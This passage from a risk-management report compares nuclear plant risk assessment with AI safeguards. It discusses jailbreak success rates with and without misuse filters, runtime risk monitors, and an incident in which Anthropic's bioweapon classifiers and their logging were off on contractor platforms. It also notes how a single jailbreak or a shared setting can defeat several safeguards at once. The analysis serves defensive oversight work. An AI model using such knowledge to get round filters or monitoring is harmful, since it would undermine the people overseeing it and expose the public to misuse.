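The uncertainty in the estimate is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Such data can't show whether the company was above or below 2 in July. Nuclear plants also have to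 act on uncertain estimates, but they usually start taking precautions at a tenth of the limit, so a small error close to the limit matters less.

The estimates also went out of date quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them from at least 1.5 in the documentation for a model released in late September, to about 1.7 for a later model, to about 1.9 once METR included unreleased models. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By then, the data in its latest risk report were more than three months old. Developers already report far more often than most plants update their PRAs, but AI systems also change much faster than plants do.

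### Proposals from safety engineering

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) borrows from the PRAs of nuclear power and aerospace. An assessor goes through the aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and available tools, and asks what hazards each could create. The assessor then traces the causal chain forwards from the system to harm in the wider world, much as an event tree does, and backwards from the harm to its possible causes, much as a fault tree does. A workbook guides the assessor in choosing bands for likelihood and severity and recording the reasons for each choice.

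The method helps with building an assessment. An earlier proposal, *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), addresses how to keep one current. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Cârlan and colleagues proposed linking its claims to measurable indicators, an idea they took from self-driving cars. If an indicator passes its limit, software flags the claim that depends on it, and people then revise the argument. They demonstrated this on a safety case template about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

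Developers have since adopted part of this idea. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* presents its argument about sabotage as numbered claims, with the evidence under each. But the company revises the argument in periodic editions, so an outdated claim can remain until the next edition.

Banerjee and Raju survey several kinds of software for monitoring a model while it runs. One, by Zhang and colleagues, combines a few human judgements with many automatic ones to estimate the lowest plausible level of current risk, so that it raises few false alarms. Another, by Hua and colleagues, chooses which of several monitors to use within a fixed budget. These programs detect when risk has passed a threshold but, as Banerjee and Raju point out, do not estimate where the risk comes from.

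CENTRY, their own model from November 2026, tries to do both. It defines risk as expected harm:

R = Σ (harm from an outcome × probability of that outcome)

The software can't observe this quantity directly. It predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and infers whether the data, the hardware or the model best explains any surprise. It then updates its estimates and restricts the use of the riskier component to keep each one within a "risk budget". The total is approximately the sum of the three parts:

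R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

Banerjee and Raju call this a restricted first approximation. It leaves out external tools, human oversight and the setting in which people use the system, although they say that analysts could add these. The omission is serious for tracking configuration changes, because a new tool permission changes something the three parts leave out. Banerjee and Raju prove that the risk stays within budget, but only under stated assumptions, and they demonstrate the method with an illustrative example.

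### Five parts of the nuclear practice

These proposals compare AI with other industries in fairly general terms. The comparison with risk monitors below is original to this report, as are the numbers in its examples unless a source is named.

A plant starts with its living PRA, a maintained risk model. The nearest equivalent in AI is the list of conditions that the EU Code requires, because it shows staff in advance which changes would undermine the assessment. But the Code allows a risk estimate as simple as "moderate", and staff can't subtract a baseline from that or recalculate it with one safeguard missing.

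The plant also needs a record of its current status. For an AI service, this record would show which model version is running, which tools it can use and which safeguards are working for each way people can access the service. The Code calls for a description of the versions in use and how their safeguards differ, which is closer to a list of installed equipment than to a list of what is out of service today.

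Anthropic's experience shows why the difference matters. The company has filters, called classifiers, meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so flagged conversations reached no reviewer. Anthropic's February risk report omitted these platforms. The company has since raised its rating of the risk as it stood in February from very low to low.

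Recalculation after a change is the weakest of the five parts. Under the Code, a company that deliberately adds a tool must reassess before release if the change is material, which is stricter than the rule for many plant modifications. After an accidental change, the company has a "reasonable" time to reassess, whereas a plant using calculated repair deadlines has at most 12 hours.

Thresholds with agreed actions already exist. Companies that follow the Code define risk tiers and describe the safeguards each tier requires. They may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise must restrict, delay or withdraw the model as necessary. However, the tiers depend mainly on a model's capabilities, which a filter outage doesn't change even though it raises the risk. The Code deals with this through a safety margin, which has to allow for safeguards that people bypass or switch off. Like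 the average maintenance probability in an ordinary PRA, the margin may be right over a year, but staff can't use it to decide what to do on the day of an outage.

Outside assessors have noticed the same emphasis on capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50 per cent for tracking risk and advised it to follow indicators besides capability. But that developer's framework includes a useful "alert threshold", which warns when a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests.

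Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. American plants choose their own colour bands for maintenance, but they need the NRC's approval to change the repair deadlines in their licences. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

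Outside inspection has grown quickly, mostly by invitation. For the November assessment, METR had access from 12 August to 29 October to Anthropic staff, internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It did not request or receive access to the models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

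Other reviews have had less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but only for one month.

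An NRC inspector can choose which job to examine and issue a violation, and METR can do neither. The EU Code partly closes this gap. It gives the AI Office reports without commercial redactions, and it normally requires companies to let independent evaluators test their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies usually cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

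### A misuse filter down for six hours

Suppose that an invented AI service handles 2 million conversations an hour and loses its weapons filter for six hours. The model still refuses dangerous requests, but some users try to get round its training with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026) gives figures that can serve as the success rates without and with a filter. If one conversation in a million is a serious attempt, the service gets two an hour:

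extra successes = attempts per hour × (rate without filter − rate with filter) × hours

2 × (0.86 − 0.044) × 6 ≈ 9.8

This has the same form as the calculation of incremental core damage probability (ICDP), but the quality of the inputs is very different:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Length of outage | 6 hours | Known, if monitoring detected the start |
| Conversations | 2 million an hour | Known |
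| Success rate with the filter | 4.4 per cent | Estimated from tests |
| Success rate without the filter | 86 per cent | Estimated from tests |
| Share that are serious attempts | One in a million | Missing; assumed here |
| Chance that a successful user causes harm | None given | Missing |
| Size of the harm | None given | Missing |

The result of 9.8 is therefore no more reliable than the guess about the number of attackers, and estimating harm from it would require two more guesses. An analyst at a plant would have a failure rate for every component in the calculation, even if some of those rates were unreliable.

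But staff can compare the outage with normal operation without knowing any of the missing inputs. With the filter working, 0.044 of attempts succeed. The outage adds 0.816, which is 18.5 times as much:

6 hours × 18.5 ≈ 111 hours, or 4.6 days of normal operation

The number of attempts appears on both sides and cancels out, as do the chance and size of the harm, as long as the outage does not change them. People who disagree about how large the normal risk is can therefore agree that six hours without the filter added 4.6 days' worth of it.

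A company could set limits in the same units. If it required precautions once an outage had added a day's worth of normal risk, staff would have about 78 minutes before they had to take them. If it suspended the service once the outage had added a week's worth, they would have nine hours to end the outage. The six-hour outage would therefore require precautions but not suspension. These limits would work like a plant's action threshold and repair deadline, but they would not show whether the normal risk was acceptable.

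### What weakens the comparison

The calculation assumes that attackers behave the same way during the outage. Storms are no more likely when a diesel generator is in maintenance, but an attacker who discovers that a filter is down can tell others. If attempts rose tenfold, the outage would add about 49 days of normal risk instead of 4.6. For the same reason, a developer has to tell its staff about an outage without alerting attackers, so it can't copy the American site that announces over loudspeakers which equipment is going out of service.

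The 4.4 per cent figure covers only the jailbreaks that testers tried, and attackers will keep looking for others between updates to the risk assessment. A diesel generator's failure rate may drift as its parts wear out, whereas the filter's can change because people are deliberately trying to defeat it.

The comparison works for an outage within one model version but not between versions. Even if the filter blocks the same share of attempts, a more capable model may give more dangerous help in the answers that get through, so the harm per successful attempt may no longer cancel out. Testing may not show how much that harm has changed. Anthropic reported that its clearest evaluations no longer register improvements in capability, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting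 harder to measure. The August report also disclosed a model in internal use that had not been through the full set of pre-release tests.

A filter handles so many messages that its developer can measure very accurately how often it blocks harmless ones. Developers have little data on how often it misses serious attempts at misuse, because these are rare and the people making them hide what they are doing. Developers also know little about what happens once other companies build a model into their products. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the data on where and how companies use models as limited and often pieced together from voluntary reports and surveys.

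AI developers have an advantage over plants in reviewing past events, because a developer that has kept its transcripts can search them for actual misuse, whereas the NRC can only calculate how likely core damage was. Anthropic used one of its models to scan every contractor message in the 133 million exchanges, and the scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from authorised attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the authorised ones, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A scan can miss things, but it lets a developer count attempts rather than guess how many there were.

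The list of possible accidents is also open-ended. A PRA for a reactor covers the ways to reach one agreed outcome, core damage. An AI assessment has to cover weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by the model and harms that nobody has described yet, and compare them on a common scale. Analysts missed accident sequences at Byron too, but they were looking for ways to reach a known outcome. Anthropic similarly concluded from the contractor platforms that other problems of the same kind, unknown to it, were now more likely.

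Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose reviewers at the invented service use the logs to close the accounts of three-quarters of successful attackers before they can do harm. If the filter fails alone, the reviewers still catch three-quarters, and the outage adds 4.6 days of normal risk, as before. If one setting disables both the filter and the logs, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the outage adds about 19 days. An analyst who treated the two failures as independent would think the double failure almost impossible. Nuclear analysts estimate how often such shared failures happen from decades of pooled event reports. AI developers have no comparable public record, although the EU Code asks for near misses in incident reports.

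### Counting safeguards

The safety function trees that plants use during outages do not require the missing probabilities. A developer could list the functions it must maintain, such as stopping a model from giving dangerous help, detecting misuse, closing accounts and withdrawing a model. For each function, it would set a minimum number of independent safeguards and decide in advance what to do if the number fell below that minimum.

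For the invented service, suppose that blocking dangerous help requires at least two safeguards. The colours follow the rule from the outage example, with yellow for exactly the minimum:

| State of the service | Safeguards left | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Normal public service | Refusals, filter | Yellow |
| Filter down | Refusals | Orange |
| Filter down, access limited to vetted users | Refusals, vetting | Yellow |
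| Filter down on a version trained not to refuse | None | Red |

An engineer on night duty can follow this table without estimating how many attackers there are. When the filter fails, the service's status turns orange and the engineer limits access to vetted users until the filter works again. The EU Code already lists restricted access as an example of a safeguard. The table also shows the danger of the last row, because developers sometimes keep for testing a version that does not refuse requests, and a filter may be the only safeguard between that version and the user.

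Counting safeguards has the same weakness here as at Davis-Besse, where two trains of emergency cooling depended on one sump. If a single jailbreak can defeat both the refusals and the filter, the normal service effectively has one safeguard, not two. When a jailbreak defeats one safeguard, testers can try it on the others to look for such overlaps. Vetting can also be weaker than it looks. Anthropic found that many of its vendors had no screening that could stop even the less skilled of the attackers it plans for.

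A count also depends on knowing that a safeguard has stopped working. The contractor platforms would have wrongly shown a working filter for eleven months. Plants limit this kind of error by testing standby equipment at fixed intervals, and a developer could test its filters far more often. Every hour, a program could test each route by sending a harmless prompt that the filter should always block and checking that the block appears in the log. This test would have caught the contractor gap on the first day if the contractor platforms had been on the list of routes.
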